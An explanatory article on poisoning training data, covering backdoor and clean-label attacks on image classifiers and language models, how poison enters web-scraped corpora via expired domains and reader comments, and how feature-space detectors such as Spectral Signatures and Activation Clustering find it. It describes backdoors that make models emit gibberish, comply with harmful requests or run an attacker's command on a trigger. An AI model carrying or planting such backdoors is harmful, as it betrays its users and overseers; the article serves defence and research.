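# Detecting poisoned training data from model representations, and auditing web-scraped corpora

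## What is poisoned training data, and what does a feature-space detector measure?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those examples, so anyone who can add examples or alter existing ones gains some influence over what the model later does. A poisoned sample is a training example that someone has added or altered to gain that influence. Attackers have many opportunities to do this because developers gather much of their data automatically from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020).

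A feature-space detector is a program that looks for poisoned items in a corpus, which may contain millions of items, too many to read by hand. It passes every item through a neural network, keeps the vector of numbers that the network computes for it, and looks for items whose vectors lie in suspicious places. It can work only if the poison changes those vectors, and some poison barely changes them.

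### What poison looks like

The standard image example is the classifier for American street signs in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Some of its training pictures showed a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note and were labelled "speed limit". The trained classifier was less than 1% less accurate on ordinary signs than a clean one, but it classified stop signs with a note as speed-limit signs. The note is the trigger, and the planted behaviour is a backdoor. Testing on ordinary signs does not reveal the backdoor, because it appears only when the trigger is in the input.

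A trigger can be as small as a single pixel. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) changed one pixel in pictures of planes and labelled them as birds. They used CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 5,000 small training images in each of ten classes. For many of their triggers, 250 poisoned images in one class made the network misclassify more than 90% of triggered test images. Their hand-picked one-pixel examples needed about 500. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 92 to 93%, the same as after clean training.

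Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch on corpora that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The models continued ordinary prompts normally but produced gibberish after the trigger phrase. Including 250 such documents was enough to create this backdoor in every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 was not enough. The text after the trigger has the same role as the false label in a poisoned image set. The lack of labels affects detection because many detectors sort samples by label before comparing them.

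Attackers have aims besides backdoors. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular input, such as a photograph, and needs no trigger when the model is in use. A cruder attack makes the model worse in general. For example, a spammer can fill junk mail with words typical of legitimate mail, so that a filter retrained on it starts to block good messages.

Poison is called clean-label when the label or caption still fits the content. The attacker changes only the content, usually slightly, and can do so for several of these aims. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a detector on seven clean-label attacks, three that targeted single images and four that planted backdoors. They also cite an earlier experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected the output of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poison that altered the image but not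 the label. Han and colleagues regard a simple check of each sample's label against those of its nearest neighbours in feature space as a strong baseline for this kind of poison. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) is therefore probably too sweeping when it argues that most training-time defences are largely ineffective against clean-label poison because the poison looks statistically benign.

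The harm a poisoned sample does doesn't depend only on how unusual it looks. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) studied simple linear classifiers. Poison optimised for maximum damage lay so far from genuine data that an ordinary outlier filter removed much of its effect. Plain label flips did less damage to an unprotected classifier but were much harder to detect, so they were the more harmful attack when the filter was used.

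### Representations, and why a trigger can show up in them

A neural network processes an input in layers. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, layer $i$ computes

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $a_0$ is the input itself, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers fixed by training, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function. Each $a_i$ is a vector, and any of them can serve as the representation of the input. If a layer has 512 units, every image becomes a point in a space of 512 dimensions. That space is the feature space, and in it a defender can measure the distance between two samples, or the angle between their vectors, or how crowded a region is. When the vector comes from a model used only to produce such vectors, the usual word is embedding.

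When Tran and colleagues tried their method on raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. Two photographs of birds already differ in thousands of pixels, so one more altered pixel doesn't stand out.

Training can amplify the difference. In the stop sign with a note, labelled as a speed limit, only the note supports that label, so training can reduce the model's error on the sample only by making the note count as strong evidence for "speed limit". The same adjustment fits all the other samples with a note, and their representations come to share a large component that ordinary speed-limit signs lack. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the model reaching one label for two different reasons. In the paper's plots of an attacked class, the representations of poisoned and legitimate samples formed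 two visible groups for handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. An unpoisoned class of reviews showed no such split.

*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) attributes the grouping of triggered samples mostly to standard end-to-end supervised training, in which the labels shape every layer and the distances between those samples shrink. If that is right, the separation depends partly on how the defender's model was trained. A network that never trained on the false labels may place the stop sign among the other stop signs even with the note attached.

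Detection also depends on the choice of layer. Chen and colleagues used the last hidden layer, just before the output. On handwritten digits, they detected more poison with that layer alone than when they added earlier layers. They thought early layers would mostly add noise, because those layers respond to low-level features such as edges. Tran and colleagues found that many of the later layers worked, and reported results for the one that removed the most poison on average. A real defender could not choose a layer this way, because it requires knowing which samples are poisoned.

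However, late layers are not always the best place to look for poisoned samples. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) plotted CIFAR-10 samples layer by layer under several attacks. When each class's poisoned images were labelled as the next class, instead of all sharing one target label, images with a patch trigger stood apart from clean ones in shallow and middle layers, but the separation faded in deeper layers. Under the same relabelling, images poisoned by slight warping hardly separated from clean ones in most layers. Latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean samples lie apart in feature space, therefore holds for some attacks in some layers, and the defender does not know in advance which.

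### The common recipe

Feature-space detectors differ a good deal in their mathematics but follow much the same five steps.

1. Choose a model. Chen and colleagues and Tran and colleagues train a network on the suspect data itself, poison included, so that the trigger's effect has a chance to develop. Han and colleagues train theirs on a separate image set, which keeps the poison from shaping the measuring instrument but gives up that amplification.

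2. Extract a vector for every sample, from one layer or from several.

3. Choose what to compare each vector with. It can be the rest of the data, the other samples of the same class, or a clean reference set, meaning examples trusted to be free of poison. Comparison within a class removes the large and innocent differences between, say, cats and lorries. It also requires classes, which a pile of web text does not have.

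4. Compute a score $s(x)$ that rises with suspicion. The simplest is the distance $\lVert r(x)-\mu\rVert$ between the representation $r(x)$ and the average $\mu$ of the comparison group. Other scores use the distance to the nearest neighbours, the position along the direction in which the group varies most, or membership of a small, tight cluster.

5. Set a threshold $t$ and flag every sample with $s(x) > t$, for removal or for a closer look.

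The last step usually relies on an unstated assumption about how much poison there is. The algorithm of Tran and colleagues takes an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples and removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a bound of 250 on CIFAR-10, it discards 375 images from each of ten classes, and at least 3,500 of the 3,750 discarded images are clean. That may be an acceptable loss from a set of some 50,000 images, but if the bound is too low, poisoned images remain in the set.

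### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a training set has 1,000 samples, 10 of them poisoned, so the poison count is 10 and the poison rate is 1%. A detector flags 40 samples.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Clean | 32 | 958 | 990 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags, here 8 of 10 (80%). The false-positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags, 32 of 990 (about 3.2%). Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, 8 of 40 (20%). So even with a false-positive rate of 3.2%, the detector produces four false alarms for every poisoned sample it catches. Accuracy would be a poor guide here, because this detector classifies 96.6% of the samples correctly, while a program that flags nothing would reach 99%.

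These three figures apply to a single threshold. The AUC measures the score without setting a threshold, as the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The example contains 10 × 990 = 9,900 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.95 would mean that the poisoned sample scores higher in 9,405 of them. An uninformative score gives an AUC of 0.5. Precision falls as poison becomes rarer, but the AUC and the two rates don't depend on how common poison is. A defender can therefore tell little from a published AUC about how many clean items they would have to throw away.

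The defender ultimately wants a model without the planted behaviour. The attack success rate measures this as how often the trained model shows the behaviour when tested. It does not follow directly from the detection figures. In one run by Tran and colleagues, the removal step missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, a true-positive rate of only 77%. After retraining, the network still gave the attacker's label to 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poison. Too few poisoned images remained to sustain the backdoor. For the language models of Souly and colleagues, the threshold for a working backdoor was somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. In such cases the number of missed samples is what matters, so a detector with a high true-positive rate on a large batch of poison can still leave enough behind for the attack to work.

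Han and colleagues therefore judge a defence by whether it stops the attack while keeping the model accurate on ordinary inputs and discarding little data. Any one of these goals is easy to achieve alone. For example, discarding most of the data defeats nearly every attack.

### Neighbouring tasks, and what the defender has to work with

Detecting poisoned samples is one of several defences, and results for one do not apply to the others. Detecting a poisoned model means deciding whether a finished network contains a backdoor, for example from its responses to a fixed set of test patterns. Recovering a trigger means searching for the smallest change to an input that pushes a network towards a given label. Goldblum and colleagues note that an unusually small change suggests a planted shortcut. Robust training leaves the poison in the data but changes the learning procedure so that the poison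 has little effect. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a scheme that isolates samples the model learns suspiciously fast and later trains the model to forget them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that defences applied after training generally assume full access to the model and a small set of clean data. Only sample detection identifies particular items, and Hou and colleagues stress that a defender can then trace these to their origin.

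In the usual threat model (the assumptions about what each side can do), the attacker can tamper with the training data and the defender trains the model. *RPP* (2026) describes the attacker as a malicious data provider who can poison a small part of the training set but has no access to the training process. This excludes the original scenario of Gu and colleagues, in which the attacker trained the model and the user never held the poisoned data. Some authors assume the attacker knows more. Tran and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who knows the network's design and the training algorithm.

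The defender has the whole suspect data set and can train on it freely, but does not know the details of the attack. In Han and colleagues' setting, the unknowns are the number of poisoned samples, the target, the false label and the method. Detectors differ in what else they assume the defender can rely on, which explains many of the differences between published results. Some assume that every class label in the training set is correct, which is suitable for clean-label poison but no help when the attacker has changed labels. Others assume no trusted data or labels and look for statistical anomalies, and according to Han and colleagues they tend to discard large amounts of clean data. A third group uses a clean reference set, which someone has to verify item by item.

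## How does poison get into a web-scraped corpus, and how much of it survives ordinary filtering?

Developers of language models take most of their training text from the open web, where outsiders can often add words to pages they don't own. The main source for open corpora is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit collects automatically and republishes regularly. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the OLMo 3 language models, and all the documents in DCLM and FineWeb, two other well-known corpora.

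### From web page to training example

A text corpus is built in stages. A crawler saves the raw HTML of each page, and an extraction program discards menus and other boilerplate and keeps the remaining text. Rule-based filters then drop pages that are on a blocklist, too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A language filter runs next. Dolma 3's filter keeps a page only if a classifier puts the probability of English above 65% and the page contains at least two very common English words. A second classifier scores quality, with a different minimum score for each topic, and deduplication removes copies.

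Developers built these steps to remove junk, and they apply them to whole pages. If the main text is a decent article, the page can pass with its reader comments included.

To build an image–caption corpus, the curator's program collects the addresses of images from crawled pages, along with the text that describes each image in the page's HTML. The usual filter relies on CLIP, a model trained on image–caption pairs that turns images and text into vectors in the same space. The filter drops pairs whose vectors have too low a cosine similarity. This should catch a crude mismatch, such as a photograph of a dog with the caption "aeroplane", but it does little against clean-label poison, because the caption fits the image.

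The curator then usually publishes the list of addresses and captions without the images, because of the images' total size and because of copyright and privacy. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion pairs, and its images would fill several hundred terabytes. Anyone who wants to train on the set downloads the images from their original sites, perhaps years after the curator last checked them.

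### Listed content can change after curation

The owner of a web address can replace the image behind it at any time, and may not be the person who put the original there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten image datasets published as lists of web addresses. All ten included expired domains, so a new buyer could choose what later downloaders received. The share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in LAION-2B-en, released in 2022, to 6.48% in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that someone could have bought for under $1,000 in total.

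The CLIP filter doesn't catch a replaced image, because the curator ran it on the original. A file hash in the list would reveal the replacement, but it would also flag harmless changes such as resizing.

Images in web-scraped datasets very often change for harmless reasons. Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M at its release with two of their own downloads from 2022. By their measure, 175 million of its roughly 400 million images had changed by the first download and 183 million by the second. They looked into a few thousand of the domains involved and found nothing malicious. In CC3M, a smaller set for which they had the original files, one domain had changed both its owner and its images, and it was serving advertisements. So in 2023 there was no sign that anyone had carried out a real attack this way, and a changed image is weak evidence of poisoning.

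An attack could still have worked. The same researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the set) in a local copy of LAION-400M without changing any captions. A CLIP-style model trained on the altered copy gave the attacker's label to a chosen image in 60% of trials. Attacks meant to make a safety filter reject a chosen harmless image succeeded more than 90% of the time.

A related problem affects text. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and any vandalism present when a snapshot is taken stays in it permanently. However, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so assessing how exposed the rest of a text corpus is requires looking at ordinary web pages.

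### Following a comment through the text pipeline

Graf and colleagues did this for reader comments. They sampled 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They posted nothing on live sites. Instead they took the saved pages, replaced existing comments with question-and-answer text averaging 37.5 words, and ran the result through the tools that OLMo's developers used for Dolma 3. Their estimate is a product of three probabilities:

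$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{text survives extraction}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

$$= 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The chance that inserted text would reach the corpus is therefore about 0.13%, or one in 750, for a page picked at random from the crawl. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the difference is too small to matter here. Breaking the last factor into its parts shows where the losses occur.

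| Stage | Share passing this stage | Share of all crawled pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Inserted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Deduplication made no difference. The three filters together removed 94.5% of the pages with inserted text, but they also removed 92.8% of the same kind of page with its natural comments left in place. The filters rejected most pages that have comments, and poison hardly affected whether a page was removed. Consistent with this, survival did not rise significantly when Graf and colleagues had a language model reword the inserted text over several rounds with feedback from the filters.

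The 3.4% probably overstates the share of pages where an outsider could post. It counts pages that display comments, even if the site requires an account or a moderator deletes spam, and the simulation includes neither obstacle. In an appendix table, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) accepted them without an account. Applying that fraction would lower the overall estimate to about 0.03%. This correction is rough because the table evidently describes a different and larger sample than the main text. The estimate also depends on a single pipeline, and commercial laboratories may crawl and filter differently.

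Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the documents left after much of the filtering. The comparison also assumes an attacker who reaches every page with a comment section. The 0.13% figure is more useful as a rate of loss, since it implies that an attacker would have to try several hundred pages for every document that ends up in the corpus.

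Advertising, another kind of outside content, doesn't get through. The same team examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages and found no text advertisements in the saved HTML. Nearly all the slots were empty placeholders that a browser fills only when it runs the page's scripts. Even on 10,000 pages loaded with scripts running, none of the text they could extract came from an advertiser. Advertising networks isolate their content from the surrounding page, which incidentally keeps it out of training data.

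### What rewriting removes and what it keeps

Some developers also have a language model paraphrase web text into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on four types of poison, using 257 to 310 documents of each type that had already passed the filters. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Paraphrasing destroyed nearly everything that depended on exact strings. Random characters following a trigger, the kind of content that teaches a model to produce gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents, and word-for-word repetitions of an earlier passage survived in 1.0%. When a trigger was paired with a harmful answer, the answer survived in 70% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%. Plain claims that one company's products were better than another's, with no trigger, survived in 65.3% of documents.

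Rewriting is therefore a fairly good defence against backdoors with an artificial trigger, but a poor one against false or slanted claims, because a good paraphrase preserves the claims a page makes. The experiment covered one trigger string in detail, and the alternatives survived at similar or lower rates. It did not test triggers made of ordinary words, which a paraphrase might well keep.

### Poison count or poison rate?

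Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that surviving poison had to make up some fixed percentage of the corpus to be dangerous. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues designed their experiments, in which 250 documents created a gibberish backdoor and 100 did not, to test that assumption.

The researchers trained 72 models on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and each configuration was trained three times with different random seeds. They measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, after the trigger. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded output, and by the end of training the increase exceeded 200 in every model with 250 or more poisoned documents. At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents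 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The results were similar even though the poisoned share differed more than twentyfold.

Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and at poison rates between 0.1% and 5%, how well it learned this depended mainly on how many poisoned samples it had processed. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished chat model (trained it further on a small specialised set) so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

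These are all simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more data. They found that the language-switching backdoor weakened slowly when training continued on clean text, and that the speed varied with how the poison had been mixed in. They did not check whether backdoors from pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

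Later work suggests that 250 is not a general threshold. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model in 161 runs to take a hidden extra action when a certain date appeared in its context. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the data, but no attack worked with fewer than 750, even where 750 made up almost half the data. With about 1,000 or more, the backdoor usually took hold. Chance mattered a lot near the boundary, where four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often took the extra action without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easy to notice. Poison is never that common in a web corpus, so this limit on the attacker doesn't apply there.

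One pretraining experiment suggests that an attacker may need even more poisoned documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 100 billion tokens, some of them poisoned, then used only clean data to train them as agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command. With 2,500 poisoned documents, it did so on 1.4% of test prompts, where one success in 32 attempts was enough to count. This is a very weak effect for ten times as many documents as the gibberish experiments used, and it comes from one training run.

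Part of the gap may come from counting documents rather than tokens. The 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents of Souly and colleagues, yet the more complicated behaviour still barely took hold. Model size also matters. When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, the success rate for one type of trigger rose from 13.1% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% in one with 4 billion. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the corpus can explain that increase.

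Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages, which is 250 documents divided by an inclusion probability of 0.13%. The same question of units arises here, because a poisoned document in the gibberish experiments contained at least 400 tokens of gibberish, while an inserted comment averaged 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments have the same effect as 250 long documents.

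Graf and colleagues trained models on comment-style poison, but they fixed its share of tokens rather than the number of pages. The poison favoured one company over a rival, and they measured how often the model then preferred the favoured name. Their results fit the number of poisoned tokens better than the share. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a rate of 0.01% gave the 65-million-parameter model about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and a rate of 0.001% gave the 709-million-parameter model about 284,000. The shifts in preference were similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points. Among models trained at the 0.001% rate, the shift ranged from 3.0 points in the smallest to 11.2 in the largest. Clean instruction training removed much of the shift. At the highest poison rate, the shift in the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 19 points to 2.6.

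Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that clearly behaved differently in *Phantom Transfer*. They fine-tuned models on short answers from another model instructed to favour a particular target, such as Catholicism, after removing every answer that openly mentioned the target. The fine-tuned models picked up the preference anyway. The attack worked as well with 2,000 of these answers and 3,000 clean ones as with 4,000 and 6,000, a 40% share in both cases.

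A plausible explanation for the disagreement, which no experiment has tested directly, is that clean data counteracts some kinds of poison more than others. A rare trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to undo the response the model has learned to it. Draganov and colleagues' poison has no trigger, only a faint bias spread across thousands of ordinary answers. Clean answers to similar questions counteract that bias, so the balance between clean and poisoned answers matters. Claims about two rival companies would be closer to the rare trigger, because few pages in a general corpus compare them. If this explanation is right, the number of poisoned examples is the safer guide for backdoors with rare triggers and for claims on obscure subjects, while their share of the data matters more for diffuse changes in behaviour.

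Share is also the natural variable for attacks that simply make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how the perplexity $P$ of clean text rises with the poison rate $\varepsilon$. In their training runs the relative increase followed a power law,

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

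where $a$ was not a whole number and drifted with model size and training time. This needs explaining, because they also prove that if the training objective depends smoothly on $\varepsilon$ around a well-defined optimum, the damage should generally grow as $\varepsilon^2$.

Their explanation starts from data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A learning procedure that cuts off extreme values loses some of that information, while one that keeps them gives the poison more influence. Halder and colleagues solve this trade-off exactly for a simple form of regression. If the chance of a value larger than $t$ falls as $t^{-q}$ and the ratio of dimensions to samples is fixed, the damage grows as $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate. With ample data for every dimension, it grows as $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$. For $q=4$ the exponents are 2/3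 and 3/2, so a tenfold cut in the poison rate would reduce the damage by a factor of about 5 in the first regime and about 32 in the second.

This is consistent with the finding that planting a backdoor takes a near-constant number of poisoned documents. Halder and colleagues measured general quality, used more poison than attack studies do, and did not test for backdoors. A corpus can contain too little poison to measurably affect a model's perplexity on clean text and still contain enough to plant a backdoor. A larger corpus gives little protection against a rare trigger and makes the poisoned documents harder to find.

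### Public campaigns to feed crawlers bad data

Some people poison web data openly, as a protest. Artists use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures slightly so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong associations. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, invites website owners to hide links to faulty training data for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the organisers say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for large American AI companies.

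Landymore reports no measured effect on any model. When the project started, it was unclear how many site owners would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter the material out. The project's stated aim is general damage rather than a backdoor, so the relevant results are those on the poisoned share of the corpus, and a few hundred pages among billions would probably have no noticeable effect. The poisoned material also comes from one project, so the pages may be similar enough for a developer to find and remove them together.

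## How do detectors find a poisoned group inside a labelled class?

Classical detectors search for poison one class at a time. They take every sample with the same label, such as all the images labelled "bird", and test whether their representations form one population or two. None of the methods below needs a clean reference set.

### Spectral Signatures: the direction of greatest variation

Tran and colleagues start with a network trained on the suspect data. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the representations of the $n$ samples in one class.

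1. Compute the average $\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$ and subtract it from every vector.
2. Stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector $v$. This is the direction in which the class varies most, or more exactly the vector of length 1 that maximises $\sum_i \big((r_i-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$.
3. Give each sample the score $s_i = \big((r_i-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$, its squared distance from the average along that direction.
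4. Remove the samples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

Poisoned samples should lie far out along $v$ because they add variance of their own. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, and the averages of the clean and poisoned groups differ by the vector $\Delta$. The covariance matrix of the class, which records how much it varies in every direction, is then

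$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The first two terms are the variation within each group. The last term adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ along the line between the two averages. If this added variance is large compared with the natural variation of the class, $v$ aligns more closely with that line and the poisoned samples get high scores.

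Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which this works. Let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and let $\varepsilon$ be less than one half. It is enough that

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

Some threshold along $v$ then has less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples above it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned samples below it. The samples above the threshold can still include almost as many clean ones as poisoned ones, so the result does not guarantee high precision.

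The required gap grows as poison becomes rarer, because fewer poisoned samples add less variance unless they lie farther out. The condition requires a gap of at least $7.7\sigma$ when 10% of the class is poisoned, $24\sigma$ at 1% and $77\sigma$ at 0.1%. It is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant, so the dependence on $1/\varepsilon$ matters more than the 6. For a finite data set, they replace the 6 with 10 and also require a number of samples that grows roughly as the number of dimensions divided by $\varepsilon$, which means a class with rarer poison must also be larger.

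In the original tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues tried 18 combinations of labels and triggers, each with 250 and with 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. Removal left at most ten poisoned images in 33 of the 36 runs, and none in 20. The retrained networks gave triggered images the attacker's label at a rate within 1.5 percentage points of a network trained on clean data. As the theory predicts, adding poisoned plane images to the bird class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second only from 1,116 to 1,207.

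A class that mixes different kinds of objects could be a problem for detection, because it has more natural variation. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and added cars with a trigger to it. Their method removed every poisoned car in all eight runs. This may not have been a hard test, because cats and dogs are similar and training no longer required the network to tell them apart.

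### Activation Clustering: splitting the class in two

Chen and colleagues divide each class into two groups instead of ranking its samples. They first reduce the last hidden layer's output to ten numbers per sample, because distances become less informative in very high dimensions. They do this with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions. ICA worked better than the more common principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. They then run k-means clustering with $k=2$, which places two centres to minimise the total squared distance from each sample to its nearest centre.

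K-means splits even a clean class into two clusters, so the detector also needs a way to tell whether either cluster is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three tests.

*Relative size.* In their experiments, the smaller cluster of a poisoned class usually contained almost exactly the share of the class that was poisoned, such as 15%, while clean classes split more evenly. A defender who expects at most a certain share of poison can flag any cluster smaller than that share. But clean and poisoned classes sometimes split in similar proportions. One clean class of handwritten digits split 30 to 70, and a poisoned class of warning signs split 29 to 71.

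The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. If $a$ is a sample's average distance to the others in its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to those in the other cluster, its silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. The class score is the average over all samples. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33, and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but this misses some poisoned classes.

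In the *reclassification* test, the defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the samples in that cluster. Let $l$ be the number that receive their original label and $p$ the number that receive the most common other label. The new network should classify stop signs falsely labelled "speed limit" as stop signs, which makes $l/p$ small. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones, so the suggested threshold of 1 separated them easily. Reclassification was the most reliable of the three tests, but it takes the most computation because it requires another round of training.

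In the original experiments, with 10% of every class poisoned in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the clusters matched the true division into clean and poisoned samples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels reached only 58.6%. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs with 15% or 33% of a class poisoned, and on film reviews with 10%. Chen and colleagues couldn't plant a working backdoor on the traffic signs with 10% poison or less, so these experiments don't show how well the method detects rarer poison.

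K-means has difficulty isolating rare poison because it favours the split that most reduces the average squared distance to the nearest centre. Separating the poisoned group from the rest reduces this distance by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, the same quantity as in the covariance formula. Cutting a bell-shaped clean class in half across its longest direction reduces it by $2\sigma^2/\pi$, or about $0.64\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance in that direction. For k-means to separate the poisoned group instead of dividing the clean samples, the group's centre therefore has to lie at least about 2.7$\sigma$ from the clean centre if the group makes up 10% of the class, 8$\sigma$ at 1% and 25$\sigma$ at 0.1%. These figures assume that the reduced coordinates keep their original scale, as they do with PCA. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering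 and Centroids Analysis* (2023) also reports that Activation Clustering does poorly when the poisoned share is very small, and attributes this to k-means's trouble with clusters of very unequal size.

### A worked example: innocent variation can hide the poison

Spectral Signatures relies on the poison lying along the direction of greatest variation. This can fail, for example, in a class of ten samples with two-dimensional representations $(x, y)$. In the eight clean samples, $x$ is −6, −2, 2 or 6 and $y$ is −1 or 1, in every combination. The two poisoned samples are at (−1, 5) and (1, 5). On a plot, the poisoned samples would stand clearly above a wide, flat band of clean points.

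For the plain spectral score, the average of all ten samples is (0, 1). The variance along each axis is

$$\text{Var}(x) = \frac{4\cdot 6^2 + 4\cdot 2^2 + 2\cdot 1^2}{10} = 16.2, \qquad \text{Var}(y) = \frac{4\cdot 0^2 + 4\cdot 2^2 + 2\cdot 4^2}{10} = 4.8.$$

The covariance between $x$ and $y$ is zero because the points are symmetric about $x=0$. The top direction is therefore the $x$ axis, and each sample's score is $x^2$. The poisoned samples get the lowest scores in the class, so if the defender removes the three highest-scoring samples (1.5 times the number of poisoned ones), all three are clean.

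Whitening corrects for the shape of the clean data. It rescales the space so that clean samples vary equally in every direction:

$$z_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(r_i - \hat\mu),$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are estimates of the clean average and the clean covariance. Here the clean average is (0, 0) and the clean variances are 20 and 1, so a point $(x, y)$ moves to $(x/\sqrt{20},\, y)$. The whole class now has a mean square of $16.2/20 = 0.81$ along the first axis and $(8\cdot 1^2 + 2\cdot 5^2)/10 = 5.8$ along the second. The top direction has switched to the $y$ axis, and the score is $y^2$.

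| Samples | Plain spectral score | Score after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| 4 clean, $x = \pm 6$ | 36 | 1 |
| 4 clean, $x = \pm 2$ | 4 | 1 |
| 2 poisoned | 1 | 25 |

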